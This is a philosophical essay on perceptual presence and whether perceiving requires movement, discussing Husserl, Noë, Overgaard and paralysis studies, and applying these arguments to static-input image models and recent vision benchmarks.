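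Bower has a better argument, which draws on research into shape perception. Zygmunt Pizlo and his colleagues pointed out that when you look at an opaque cube from a suitable angle, you see only three of its six faces, but seven of its eight corners and nine of its twelve edges. They built a computer model that recovers the three-dimensional shapes of many objects from a single two-dimensional image. Bower concludes that one view is often enough to determine a shape, so perceivers don't need to anticipate any others. When a view is ambiguous, the visual system can favour simple and symmetrical shapes, or ones that have been common and useful in the past.

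This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that we must *find out* an object's shape by anticipating how it would look from elsewhere. Noë can reply that how a perceiver arrives at a shape is a separate question from what it is to perceive the shape. The two sides are also closer than they seem. Anything that has the cube's shape right has the information needed to work out how the cube would look from any position, which is most of the function *a*(*k*). They disagree about whether grasping the shape consists in being ready for those other views or merely makes it possible to predict them.

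Bower argues that being surprised by an object's hidden side doesn't show that you anticipated how it would look. If a ball turns round and its other side has a different pattern, you are surprised because you saw the ball as patterned in one way, remembered it, and then saw that it was patterned in another. The conflict between the two experiences is enough to explain the surprise, without any earlier experience of the hidden side. In a harder case, somebody swaps your favourite old shirt for a new one of the same make, and you are startled when you turn it over and the familiar stain is missing. Bower says your beliefs about the shirt could explain this, even if you weren't thinking about the stain.

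His explanation works for the ball and the cabinet, but not for the cup that keeps its face towards you as you walk around it. Your two views of that cup match perfectly, so what you see now conflicts with how you have moved, not with what you remember seeing. Perceivers therefore need some record of how they have moved, as Husserl and Noë both say. But this doesn't prove that you perceived the hidden side beforehand, because your visual system might have worked out only afterwards that a stationary cup would have looked different by now.

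Psychologists use the term "amodal completion" for seeing a partly hidden thing as complete, and they often describe it as filling in missing parts. Bower thinks this description is just a convenient way of talking. When psychologists explain how completion works, they refer to properties such as shape and contour, and you can see an object as egg-shaped without experiencing its far surface.

Yet Bower's own description of looking at a kiwi comes close to Husserl's. He says that you see its outline as a place where the fruit continues out of view, not as an edge where it stops. The appearance points beyond itself, which is more or less what Husserl meant by a horizon. Bower has good grounds to reject only a richer claim, that particular hidden features are visually present. You may remember that there is writing on the back of the cup, but if knowing that the kiwi is only half there doesn't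 change how it looks, knowing about the writing probably doesn't change how the cup looks either. *Enactivism and the “problem” of perceptual presence* suggests a similar amendment to Noë's account, arguing that it needs the idea that perceptual experience is in an important way indeterminate.

The half kiwi also shows that your sense of an object's unseen parts can be mistaken, because the fruit looks as though it continues where it doesn't. By Burge's test, that mistake is evidence that you are perceiving a solid object, not just registering light.

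## Whether a perceiver must be able to move

Husserl and Noë both explain our awareness of a cup's unseen back in terms of what we would see if we moved. Suppose someone is strapped into a chair in front of the cup. She can't walk round it, but she still knows that she would see the writing on the back if she did. Noë's *Action in Perception* is inconsistent about whether perceiving requires the ability to move or only this kind of knowledge.

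Hickerson (2007), in *Knowing How to Possibly Act*, finds three theories in Noë's book and complains that Noë doesn't distinguish them. On what Hickerson calls the Husserlian view, what you perceive depends on your present sensations and on what you would sense from other positions. He uses the name only as a label, and says the view isn't one of Husserl's full theories, since it leaves out the experience of being able to move, which Husserl thought essential. On the strong claim, you perceive only if you actually do something, such as crane your neck or run your hand along an edge. On the possible-action view, which Hickerson thinks is the best version of Noë's theory, you have to understand how various movements would affect what you perceive, but you needn't make any of them.

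One passage that Hickerson quotes contains all three views. Noë is discussing how you see that something is rectangular when its outline isn't a rectangle from where you stand. He says that you encounter the rectangularity in the way the outline varies as you move, which is the strong claim. Then he says that you encounter a thing's real shape only by exploring, "or by being able to explore", which is the possible-action view. Finally, he locates the real shape in the *possible changes* in the outline, which is the Husserlian view, since these changes are possible whether or not anyone understands them or can bring them about.

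Elsewhere Noë takes clearer positions, but not always the same one. He opens his own summary of the book by calling perception a way of acting, something we do and not something that happens in us. But in the book he allows that someone who cannot move could see a thing as being on her left, and he rules out only a perceiver with no sensorimotor understanding. Hickerson treats this concession as decisive and suggests that the book should have been called *Possible Action in Perception*.

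Hickerson notes that a "possible" action may not be physically possible for the person who is perceiving. A woman with a severed spinal cord can't lean over, so if leaning over still counts among her possible actions, "possible" describes what she understands rather than what she can do. The possible-action view therefore requires understanding but not the ability to move.

The Husserlian view drops the understanding as well. Hickerson thinks it may still explain why the cup seems to have a back, since the back is just what you would sense from behind. He objects that Noë never shows that you need to *know* anything about this. But there is also a fact about what a camera bolted to a wall would register from behind the cup, and nobody would say that this fact makes the camera aware of the back. The fact has to make some difference to the perceiver now. In a passage Hickerson quotes, Noë likewise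 says that your present sense of the back depends on your present grasp of how movement would affect what you sense, not merely on the fact that it would. Hickerson may be right that this grasp needn't be know-how, but it has to be something in the perceiver.

Hickerson also argues that a child must perceive at least once without sensorimotor knowledge, because when she first moves through unfamiliar surroundings, she is only beginning to learn how her sensations vary with her movements. Noë would deny that she is perceiving yet. He could say that she has sensations at first, and that perception and sensorimotor knowledge develop together, much as a child comes to understand a language while learning its words. This answer seems fair, but it leaves no sharp line between creatures that have sensorimotor knowledge and those that don't.

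### Seeing while unable to move

Noë gives two explanations of how his theory allows for the fact that paralysed people can see. The first is that quadriplegics do move, because they can turn their eyes and heads and get about in wheelchairs. He adds that even people who can neither move nor feel anything below the neck must constantly work to stay balanced in a chair they can't feel. The second is that paralysed people still understand how movement changes stimulation. Hickerson calls the first explanation "holding ground", because it tries to save the strong claim, and the second "giving ground". If the understanding is enough for perception, it doesn't matter how much these people move.

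The claim that a perceiver need not be able to move is harder to defend if the eyes can't move too. Noë predicts that complete paralysis of the eyes would cause blindness, since images held still on the retina fade. Hickerson answers that many eye movements are reflexes, unlike peering at something or reaching for your glasses. Even if we needed these reflexes to see, this wouldn't show that we need to *act*.

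Gilchrist, Brown and Findlay (1997), in *Saccades without eye movements*, described a woman who could not move her eyes but whose visual perception was surprisingly normal. She could read fast. When other people read, their eyes jump along the line and pause after each jump, and she made these jumps with her head. *Using the eye-movement system to control the head* (Gilchrist, Brown and colleagues, 1998) reports how she moved her head during four standard tests of eye movement. On all four, her head behaved much as other people's eyes do, and the researchers concluded that the brain mechanisms that usually move the eyes were probably moving her head.

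Some people have never been able to move their eyes properly. In congenital fibrosis of the extraocular muscles, the nerve cells that should control the eye muscles develop abnormally. People with the condition often hold their chins up and follow objects with their heads, according to *Congenital Fibrosis of the Extraocular Muscles Overview*. They typically lack binocular vision. *Horizontal gaze palsy with progressive scoliosis* describes a 55-year-old woman who had trouble turning her eyes left or right since childhood and relied heavily on turning her neck. She could move her eyes up and down, and the sharpness and extent of her vision were normal.

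People can see well without the usual eye movements, but all of these patients use other movements instead. This is roughly what Noë would expect, because his theory is about a perceiver's movements in general, not just eye movements. A better test would be a person who can see but can't move at all.

Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Visual experiences during paralysis*, tested the vision of six volunteers for a few minutes each. The volunteers were taking part in a brain-recording study that required a drug that paralyses every voluntary muscle but leaves the person awake. The researchers lifted the volunteers' eyelids, and electrical recordings confirmed that their eye muscles were inactive. All six later said that their vision had seemed normal, though one had a contact lens out of place and one noticed that parts of the scene had partly faded.

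The researchers then asked the volunteers to look at people standing to the left and right of them. Nobody's eyes moved, but four volunteers saw each face as clearly as if they had turned to look at it. This extra clarity was probably an illusion, because when the researchers held up an unfamiliar sentence, one volunteer could read only a few words in the middle and another could read none of it. Whitham and colleagues suggest that attention and the memory of familiar faces supplied the detail.

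With the lights off and a single small light in front of them, the volunteers tried to look elsewhere. Three saw the light move in the direction they were trying to look, and a fourth saw it move when trying to look at the people he or she remembered standing nearby. Neither the light nor their eyes were making these movements, but three volunteers could control the apparent motion well enough to draw circles, triangles and a spiral. One attempt at a signature failed.

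This illusion resembles the cup that seems to turn as you walk round it because it keeps the same face towards you. If you turn your eyes left, a stationary light should shift to the right in your view. If it stays in the middle, it must have moved left as well. The volunteers' visual systems seem to have treated the attempt to look left as if it had succeeded. Whitham and colleagues think the brain uses a copy of its command to the eyes to work out where things are. They also offer an explanation in O'Regan and Noë's terms, that the volunteers were exercising their usual skill at exploring although their eyes didn't move. Both explanations require some record of the attempt, and both imply that what the volunteers saw depended on what a movement *would* have done.

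The strong claim could still be true if trying to look left counts as an action. But vision seemed normal as soon as the researchers opened the volunteers' eyes, whatever the volunteers were trying to do. Noë's prediction of blindness is harder to assess, because nobody clamped the volunteers' heads, and neither a face nor a hand-held light stays perfectly still. Whitham and colleagues think these small movements probably kept the scene from fading for most of the volunteers. If so, the perceiver needs input that changes but doesn't have to cause the change.

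Briefly flashed pictures raise the same difficulty for the strong claim, and no drugs are involved. People can often tell what a photograph shows when it appears for a few hundredths of a second. The eyes usually need about a fifth of a second to start moving towards something new, so the picture is gone before the viewer can look around it.

O'Regan and Noë allow for short gaps in exploration, but that doesn't help here, because the viewer has never explored the photograph. Noë would do better to return to the possible-action view and say that the viewer understands how a dog or a car would look from other positions, and that the flash lasts long enough for the viewer to use this understanding.

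The strong claim is therefore probably false, at least for adults. But every adult in these cases had spent years moving around, and even those who had never moved their eyes had moved their heads, so the cases can't show whether someone could perceive without understanding movement. Philosophers have had to use imaginary people to explore that question.

### The inert perceiver and the Weather Watchers

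Noë bases his imaginary case on the real one of Ian Waterman, who as a young man caught a virus and lost all feeling from the neck down, apart from pain and temperature. He also lost the sense of where his limbs were and how they were moving. His motor nerves still worked, but without this feedback he could not control his body and was in effect paralysed. He eventually learned to move by watching his limbs with great concentration, but he fell down if the lights went out.

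Noë describes a case in which you have lost your sense of position and movement, as Waterman did, and are also blind and deaf, but your skin can still feel. He admits that the case doesn't quite work, because the sense of position depends partly on the skin. You would be unable to do anything with your body. If somebody pressed a warm spoon against your thigh, Noë thinks you would feel warmth, but perhaps not warmth *on your thigh*, and certainly not the warmth of a thing outside you. You might infer that something warm was touching you, but he calls this sensation plus guesswork. He says we normally feel a fly on an arm as a fly in a particular place only because we understand that pulling the arm back would take it away from the fly.

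It matters a great deal when you became inert. If it happened last year, you presumably still understand how touch varies with movement, as Noë says paralysed people do, so he should expect you to perceive the spoon. His verdict that you couldn't makes more sense for someone whose sensations have never had any familiar connection with movement, which is how he later describes the person. But such a person has no sense of position, no history of movement and no control over anything, so even if Noë is right that she couldn't perceive the spoon, it would be hard to know which of these lacks explained it.

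Noë also asks how you could perceive that a box is rectangular without moving it across your skin or moving your skin across it. But someone else could do the moving. If a nurse slid the box's edges and corners along your arm every morning, your sensations would have a regular order even though you didn't produce it. Noë gives no reason why you couldn't learn something about boxes this way.

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson describes the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures rooted to the ground like trees. They can see the sky and hope that the clouds will bring rain. One of them watches a seed lodge between two rocks by a river and comes to believe that a tree may grow there. Strawson sees nothing incoherent in this. If he is right, seeing doesn't require the ability to move, even though every seeing creature that actually exists may well be able to move.

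Weather Watchers are a good counterexample to the claim that perceivers must be able to move, but not to the claim that perceivers must *understand* movement. Overgaard points out that in Strawson's story they begin life as mobile youngsters and take root later. They could easily remember, or at least have kept a feel for, what it is like to walk round a rock. A challenge to Noë's requirement of understanding would need Weather Watchers who had been rooted from the start and had no idea that they could be anywhere else.

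### Overgaard's three theses

Overgaard separates three things that a perceiver of objects in space might need:

1. an implicit understanding of oneself as something that could move or be moved;
2. some past experience of moving or being moved;
3. some past experience of moving *oneself*.

He accepts that perception requires understanding and past experience, but denies that some of this experience must be active. He attributes the requirement of active experience to Noë and thinks Husserl comes close to it. In a late work, Husserl called the active functioning of the body essential to all experience of physical things, although his 1907 lectures also discuss being moved passively.

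Overgaard bases the first thesis on the problem of perceptual presence. He thinks we can explain how the back of the cup is available to us only by referring to places we could go or be taken to. Peter Poellner had already attacked this idea in a 2007 discussion of Husserl. Poellner imagines creatures who are paralysed from birth and can't think of themselves as moving. He asks why they couldn't still take the things around them to have other sides, which someone could see from somewhere else.

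Poellner offers an analogy with time. We can think of Napoleon studying his maps for an hour on the eve of the battle of Jena, although we can't witness this and have no clear idea of what it would be to "move" to 1806. He argues that if we can grasp that a past event has features we can't reach, a motionless creature could grasp that a cup has features it can't reach. He suspects that Husserl described how human beings happen to represent space and mistook this for what any perceiver must do.

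Overgaard replies that Husserl can accept features that nobody could go and witness. Another person's feelings are like this, and so are past events, because being out of reach is part of being past. But the back of the cup is within reach. It seems to be there now, along with the front, and that is what needs explaining. A simpler weakness in the analogy is that we only *think* about Napoleon. Nobody looks at a map table in Jena and sees it as having had Napoleon bent over it in 1806. Poellner's example shows that we can think about things we couldn't get to. His creatures may be able to do the same, but the example leaves open whether they could perceive a cup as having a back.

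Poellner asks why the perceiver has to be the one who moves. A creature that never moved could watch cups being turned and tilted, and understand a cup's hidden side as whatever would come into view if the *cup* moved. Prinz suggests the same and adds that the visual system could learn this without help from the systems that control movement. Noë's account allows for this possibility, since sensorimotor knowledge as he describes it also covers what happens when the object moves.

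Overgaard answers with the rim of his coffee cup. Suppose that a creature receives a circular shape, which gradually becomes a narrower and narrower ellipse. There are three things that could be happening:

- the rim is being squashed;
- the cup is tilting away;
- the creature is moving to a lower viewpoint.

A creature with no notion of its own movement can't consider the possibility that it has moved. Overgaard thinks it also couldn't distinguish a squashed cup from a tilted one. The distinction would hardly make sense to it, because it has no conception of a place from which the cup would look circular again. Every change in what it sensed would then be a change in the thing it saw, so it would not be seeing a stable object.

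He is right that the ellipses alone don't settle the matter. From far enough away, a round rim tilted by an angle *θ* from face-on has an outline whose short axis is cos *θ* times its long axis. At tilts of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the ratio of short axis to long is 1, 0.97, 0.87, 0.71 and 0.5. A rubber rim squashed at the right speed would produce the same series.

But the outlines of the cup's handle, writing and inside wall change along with the rim's, and if the cup is rigid, the same angle *θ* governs all of these changes. A rubber cup could produce the same changes only by deforming everywhere in exactly the right way. A motionless creature that had watched many cups tilt might well come to treat changes that fit a single angle differently from changes that don't. It could expect the handle to reappear at a certain moment and be surprised if it didn't.

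Overgaard would say that this begs the question, because the creature must already take the cup to have other sides before it can see movement as *revealing* them. It isn't obvious that taking the cup this way has to come first. The creature might begin by predicting shapes and, as it improves, come to treat the handle as something that persists out of sight. It is much harder to say whether this would feel to the creature like seeing a cup with a back.

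Overgaard cares most about that last question. He wants to make the creature's experience intelligible "from the inside", so he is asking about conscious experience as well as perception. If perception can be unconscious, a creature might perceive cups without having any experience for us to imagine.

Overgaard's standard of proof is also unusual. Ordinarily, one coherent counterexample refutes the claim that something is necessary. For example, seeing doesn't require believing, because you can see a pink rat without believing that there is one if you know that you have taken LSD. Overgaard accepts that a motionless creature may be able to have experiences just like ours without contradiction, but he claims that we can't make such experiences *fully intelligible* to ourselves. He takes this to be the kind of condition that Husserl was looking for. It is weaker than logical necessity. Our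 failure to understand how such a creature sees might be due to something about the creature, or only to the fact that we have always been able to move.

The step from understanding to experience is weaker still. Overgaard finds it plausible that nobody could understand self-movement without having experienced it, but he says he is assuming this, not arguing for it. Someone who thinks the understanding could be innate can accept his first thesis and reject the other two. Overgaard grants that there may be no logical reason why a notion of things with unseen sides couldn't be innate. He objects only that calling it innate doesn't explain what the unseen sides are like for a creature that can't imagine going to look at them. He is right, but where a creature got its understanding is a separate question from what that understanding consists in.

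### Being moved by something else

If perception requires experience of movement, being carried might still be enough. Overgaard imagines creatures that can't move themselves but are moved around by other things, and he considers three reasons to think they couldn't perceive objects in space.

Marc Jeannerod and Elisabeth Pacherie argued in 2004 that a creature that can't move itself couldn't tell changes in its own position from changes in the world. Overgaard thinks this is plainly wrong. If somebody lifts your arm, you can feel where it goes. The balance organs in your inner ear register when a car speeds up or slows down. You can also see the difference, as Gibson stressed. From a moving train, the whole landscape streams past, with nearby things going faster than distant ones, but when a cow walks by, the rest of the field stays still. People do make mistakes, as when the train on the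 next track pulls out and they think their own has started. They can also misjudge passive movements of the eye. If you close one eye and gently push the other with a finger, the scene seems to move. But a creature can have a way of telling the two kinds of change apart even if it sometimes gets them wrong.

Overgaard raised the next worry himself, in an earlier paper with Thor Grünbaum. A creature that was only ever carried might notice which movements went with which changes in its view, but have no idea of any movements besides those it underwent. It would then have no sense of the other views that a cup offers. Overgaard now thinks it would have such a sense. A creature carried forwards in a straight line would come to expect this to continue and be surprised when it stopped, so it would have some idea of a movement that could have continued but didn't. He adds that the creature would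 need to be moved in varied ways. Being carried towards and away from things would probably not be enough, and it would have to travel *round* some of them to discover that they have backs.

The remaining objection is that the back of a cup would never be at the creature's disposal, because the creature can't go and look, as we can, but has to wait until something happens to take it there. Overgaard agrees that this is an enormous difference. If the creature saw a circle narrow into an ellipse, it could tell from the rest of the scene that its own position hadn't changed. But it could find out whether the cup had tilted or changed shape only if it happened to be carried to the right place, so most such questions would go unanswered. Even so, hidden sides would sometimes come into view in an orderly way, so he thinks they could be accessible in a thin sense.

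This argument is persuasive about learning, because information about a movement can be useful to someone who didn't control it, as the note about the camera was in the example of the two tiles. The kittens that were carried in Held and Hein's experiment are weak evidence against it, since they may have seen depth but failed to act on it.

It is less persuasive as a defence of Noë's explanation of presence. Noë says the back of a tomato is present to you because you know how to bring it into view. The carried creature doesn't know how to bring anything into view, but it knows what it would see if something moved it. If that knowledge is enough for the tomato to seem whole, then control over one's movements isn't what makes it seem whole, and the understanding of movement that perception requires doesn't have to be a bodily *skill*. Noë would have to give up his claim that only creatures with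 certain bodily skills can perceive, but he could keep nearly everything else.

### Eight conditions

Husserl, Noë and Overgaard disagree partly because "perceiving requires movement" conflates several conditions. Some concern what a perceiver understands, others concern what has happened to it or what it is doing at the moment, and some have nothing directly to do with movement.

The most basic condition for perception is that something must register the object. Noë accepts an example from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy in which you find out that there is a wall in front of you by pressing it with a numb hand. You would probably need feelings elsewhere, perhaps in your arm, but you would perceive the wall without attending to your arm. Blind people do something similar with the tip of a cane. So perceivers need some sensory stimulation, but they don't need to feel anything at the point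 of contact.

Thought is at the other end of the list. O'Regan and Noë required it only for visual *awareness*, but Noë later said that creatures without thought could never see or have any perceptual experience with content. This would exclude many of the simple animals that Burge says can perceive. Subliminal perception also counts against requiring thought, at least if "use" means use that the perceiver knows about.

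In the table, "co-intending" is Husserl's term for being aware of an object's hidden sides along with the visible one. The imagined cases count against a proposed condition for perception only if the creatures in them could perceive, and the two sides usually disagree about that.

| Condition | Who requires it | What counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Registering stimulation | Husserl, Noë | Nothing, though the numb hand shows that feeling at the point of contact isn't needed |
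| 2. Apprehending it as the appearance of an object | Husserl; Noë gives a similar job to skill | No clear case |
| 3. Co-intending hidden sides | Husserl, Noë, Overgaard | Bower's argument that one view often fixes a solid shape |
| 4. Understanding how one's own movement would change appearances | Husserl, Noë, Overgaard | Newly sighted children who fell for illusions (weakly); Poellner's motionless creatures (imagined) |
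| 5. Having been moved, by oneself or by something else | Overgaard, as an assumption | A creature with innate understanding (imagined) |
| 6. Having moved oneself | Noë; Husserl comes close | Overgaard's carried creatures (imagined) |
| 7. Exploring now | O'Regan and Noë; Noë in some passages | Flashed pictures; the paralysed volunteers |
| 8. Using what one senses in thought and planning | Noë; O'Regan and Noë for awareness only | Subliminal perception; simple animals, if Burge is right |

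## What systems given only still images can meet

An image model that answers a question about one photograph fails three of the eight conditions. It has never moved itself or been carried around a cup, and it does not explore while working out its answer. These failures count against it less than they seem to. Overgaard only assumed that perceivers must have been moved, and the evidence from flashed pictures and the paralysed volunteers makes it unlikely that perceivers must be exploring at the time. The case against image models rests mainly on the fourth condition, which requires understanding how one's own movement would change appearances.

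### The argument from missing movement

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To perceive, a system must have mastered how its own movements change its sensory input.
2. A static-input system makes no movements that change its sensory input.
3. A system that makes no such movements can't have mastered how they change its input.
4. So a static-input system doesn't perceive.

The first premise is Noë's theory. One of his examples of the bodily skills a perceiver needs is a basic familiarity with the sensory effects of moving one's eyes or hands. Rafiee and Sutton want AI researchers to adopt much the same idea. The second premise only defines a static-input system. Anyone who accepts both premises and still thinks that image models might perceive must deny that mastery requires movement.

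The six paralysed volunteers whom Whitham and colleagues studied could still see, so on Noë's account they kept their sensorimotor mastery. This is a good reason to deny that mastery requires the ability to move. Their mastery was presumably a lasting state that supported many conditionals, such as "if I leaned left, the handle would come into view". Perhaps a machine could get into a similar state in another way. Engineers could train a model on millions of sets of photographs, each set showing one scene from several places, along with the position of each camera. The model might then learn to predict, from one photograph of a cup and a description of a camera movement, how the cup would look afterwards.

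Noë could point out that the volunteers learned by moving and the model didn't. But if an exact copy of one volunteer came into existence by chance, already paralysed, it would never have moved either. Its brain and eyes would be doing the same things as the volunteer's, so it would be odd to say that the volunteer sees the ceiling and the copy doesn't. Some philosophers would say so, because they think that what a mental state is about depends on its history. Noë has little reason to agree, because his account is concerned with a perceiver's present grasp of movement, not with how the perceiver acquired it.

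A better answer is that the model's knowledge would be about cameras in general, whereas the volunteer's is about herself. She knows that if she turned her eyes left, the light would shift to the right, and when the drug wears off, she can turn them and it does. The model may be able to work out where the camera stood for a photograph of a cup, but that camera isn't part of the model, and the model's next input may be a chest X-ray. No law connects anyone's movement with the change from the cup to the X-ray. A static-input system therefore has no sensorimotor contingencies of its own to master. Overgaard's carried creature does have some, although it controls nothing, because its view changes lawfully wherever it is carried.

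This seems to me a good answer to the reply from paralysis, but it depends entirely on the word "own" in the first premise, and it isn't obvious why perceiving a cup should require knowledge of one's own viewpoint. A person looking at a photograph of a cup takes the cup to have a far side, even though walking past the photograph never brings the hidden handle into view. She is using knowledge of how cups look from elsewhere, and it applies to the photographer's position, not hers. Noë could say that she is applying knowledge that on other occasions is about her own position, and that the model has no such knowledge to apply. Husserl would say that she isn't perceiving the cup at all, since this is image consciousness. That would rule out the model too, but only in the way it rules out anyone looking at a photograph.

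If the sensorimotor account requires a system to have knowledge of its own viewpoint, no experiment on an image model could show that it meets the requirement. If knowledge of viewpoints in general is enough, whether image models have it is an empirical question.

### Registering an image and taking it as an object

Image models meet the condition of registering stimulation, though indirectly. A chip in someone's phone registered the light from the cup, perhaps years ago, and the model later received the image file. One can treat the phone as the model's sense organ, even though it isn't part of the model.

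The Turing Eye Test shows how little registering guarantees. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built it from 490 images and described it in *Position*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Some of the images contain words made out of scenery, and up close you see only the details of the scenery. Others contain distorted characters on curved surfaces, patterns like those in colour-blindness tests, or several Chinese characters fused into one. The 15 models tested included Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1. None averaged more than 0.2% correct on the first attempt, or more than 0.4% with 32 attempts at each image.

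Gao and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three of the four kinds of image, changing a different part of the model each time. Training only the vision encoder raised first-attempt accuracy from zero to between 87% and 94%. Training only the language model left it below 1%. The colour values had contained the answer, but the original encoder didn't represent it in a form the language model could use. Shrinking the images also helped with the hidden words. A person would get the same benefit by stepping back, which is the kind of thing Noë means when he calls seeing an activity.

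Apprehension, taken as a function, requires more. Recent experiments happen to test something like each of the two abilities that Husserl illustrated with the wax figure and the box.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models (VLMs) on pictures that look alike but need different answers. VLMs are image models that answer in words. The researchers started with 27 classic illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. They altered the pictures so that the targets, such as the two circles, really differed, by varying amounts. They also made control versions without the shapes that cause the illusion. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly both when asked whether the targets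 were the same and when asked whether they were different.

| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Classic targets, no illusion | Altered targets, no illusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
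| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 seems to have recognised a famous picture and given the textbook answer. To distinguish this from poor vision, Sun and colleagues divided each model's drop on the illusions by its drop on the controls. The ratio is 1.97 for GPT-5, which they read as memory overriding the picture, and about 1 for Claude Opus 4.1, which they read as memory and the picture competing. The small Qwen model's ratio is 0.13, and its problem was mostly poor vision.

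Across the classic and altered illusions, none of the 15 models averaged above 48.5%. If "same" is the right answer to the classic pictures and "different" to the altered ones, as with the circles, a model that always answered "same" would average 50%. In that case, none of the models showed any overall ability to tell equal targets from unequal ones when the illusion was present. GPT-5 averaged 74% without the illusion, so it can compare shapes to some extent.

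Sun and colleagues also prompted the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score on the altered pictures rose by 64 points, which they interpret as revealing a visual ability that memory normally suppresses. But its score on the classic pictures fell by 84 points. Both changes would also occur if the model had merely switched from answering "same" to answering "different", which seems the more likely explanation.

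These errors are also the wrong kind to meet Burge's condition. GPT-5 was wrong about the altered circles because it was too familiar with the original picture, and someone reciting the textbook answer with her eyes shut would make the same mistake. The newly sighted boys, by contrast, judged equal lines unequal because the arrowheads made them look that way.

Trott, in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, describes a similar result for counting. When researchers changed the number of rows on a chessboard or legs on a horse, five leading models gave the right number only about 17.5% of the time, and telling them to rely on the image alone raised this by about two percentage points. Trott warns that such models keep changing. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are evidence of what can go wrong in a system of this type, but rather weak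 evidence of what the newest models would do.

### The same thing from another side

The box requires the opposite ability, taking different input as coming from one thing. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) showed people and models three images at a time, two of one object from different viewpoints and one of a different object. The task was to find the odd one out. The objects ranged from chairs and tables to unnamed abstract shapes. The more than 300 people who took part scored 78.9%, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and the best possible performance scores 100%.

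A model called VGGT scored 83.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. Its developers had trained it on sets of photographs taken from different places in the same scene to predict where each camera stood and how far away everything was. They had not trained it to find the odd one out. Bonnen and colleagues gave it the images in pairs and used its own estimates of how reliable its depth predictions were, assuming these would be higher when both images showed the same object. The estimates also predicted which trials people would find hard: people were right 63.0% of the time where the model was least confident, and 92.5% where it was most confident.

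DINOv2, which learned from unrelated pictures, scored 28.5%. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so whatever made the difference came later. (The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Bonnen and colleagues picked DINOv2's answer by finding the image whose features were least similar to the others.)

VGGT takes several photographs at once, but its input is still static. It nevertheless treats very different images as coming from one shape, which is most of what the argument from the box required. It would presumably also treat two identical cups as one, but so would a person who had only the photographs.

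### Two Husserlian readings of neural networks

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that deep convolutional networks, an older type of image model, form categories in the way empiricists thought people do, by generalising from similarities and leaving out differences. This makes Husserl's objection to the empiricist explanation relevant again. In the *Logical Investigations*, he argued that it is circular. A white cup is like a white plate in colour and like a brown mug in shape. To group the cup with the mug, you have to compare them *in respect of shape*, so you must already have the idea of shape that the comparison was meant to produce. Defining shape as whatever all such pairs have in common doesn't help, because the pairs would also have to resemble one another in some respect, which raises the same problem.

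If Buckner is right about the networks, they have the same problem. They would form blends of similar things, something like "cuppishness over here", rather than represent a cup that could be the same one as yesterday's. One suggested remedy is to add identity, plurals, pronouns, and words such as "some" and "every", which the philosopher W. V. Quine thought necessary for talking about objects at all.

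The circle is only a minor problem for an account of how a network sorts pictures. Training rewards some groupings and penalises others, which settles which similarities count without the network needing an idea of shape beforehand. Husserl wanted to explain how someone can *mean* shape, and a network may sort by shape without meaning anything. The worry about objects is more serious, but Quine's remedy sets too high a standard for perception. Animals manage without pronouns, and Burge thinks that very simple ones perceive. The odd-one-out test suggests a less verbal requirement. Similarity between DINOv2's features was a poor guide to which images showed the same object, while VGGT, which had learned how views of one scene fit together, did as well as people without quantifiers.

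Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, draw a different lesson from phenomenology. They reject the assumption that networks contain representations of outside things. A programmer decides what each symbol in an ordinary program stands for, but nobody does this for a trained network, which has only weights, fixed once training ends, and patterns of activity that vary with the input. They argue that reading those patterns as symbols for edges or cups is a philosophical choice that the technical facts don't require. They outline a research programme that would describe what networks do in concepts taken from the careful description of lived experience, setting aside the brain and the question of what exists outside the mind. A network's opacity then seems less strange, since we can't break our own recognition of a face into steps either.

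It is a useful warning against finding a pattern in a network and claiming that the network has a picture of the cup. Husserl made nearly the same complaint about images in the mind. But describing a network in terms borrowed from experience is no evidence that the network has experience, and giving up representations makes misperception hard to explain. Burge's perceiver represents the rim as round and can be wrong about it, while a network without representations seems able only to fail at its task. Under either description, researchers can still find out what information a network's activity carries and what happens when they change it.

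### Depth and hidden sides

As the two tiles showed, geometry can't recover absolute distance from a single photograph, but image models can estimate it. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, an image generator tuned to paint a map of how far away each part of a photograph is. For a snapshot from a consumer device, unlike anything in its training, the estimate agreed with distances measured on Google Maps. Vision Banana presumably relies on how big things usually are, so a photograph of a good enough model village ought to fool it, as such photographs sometimes fool people. It can also paint the direction in which each surface faces.

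The third condition concerns the backs of things, while everything so far concerns their fronts. In *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations*, Akola and Fouhey (2026) looked for information about hidden surfaces in the internal representations of VGGT and a similar model, WorldMirror. A line from the camera through one pixel into the scene might meet the front of a cup, then its back, then perhaps a book behind it. Akola and Fouhey left the models unchanged and trained only a linear readout to estimate the distance to each successive surface. The readout's typical error was about 20% for VGGT and 17% for WorldMirror, compared with about 32% when the dataset's average layout was used for every picture.

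The readout was trained on correct answers, but it is too simple to have worked out the back of a cup from the colours of its front, so the models' own features must carry much of the information. The models may not use that information, however. Their ordinary task is to report visible surfaces, and a readout can pick up information that has no effect on what a model does.

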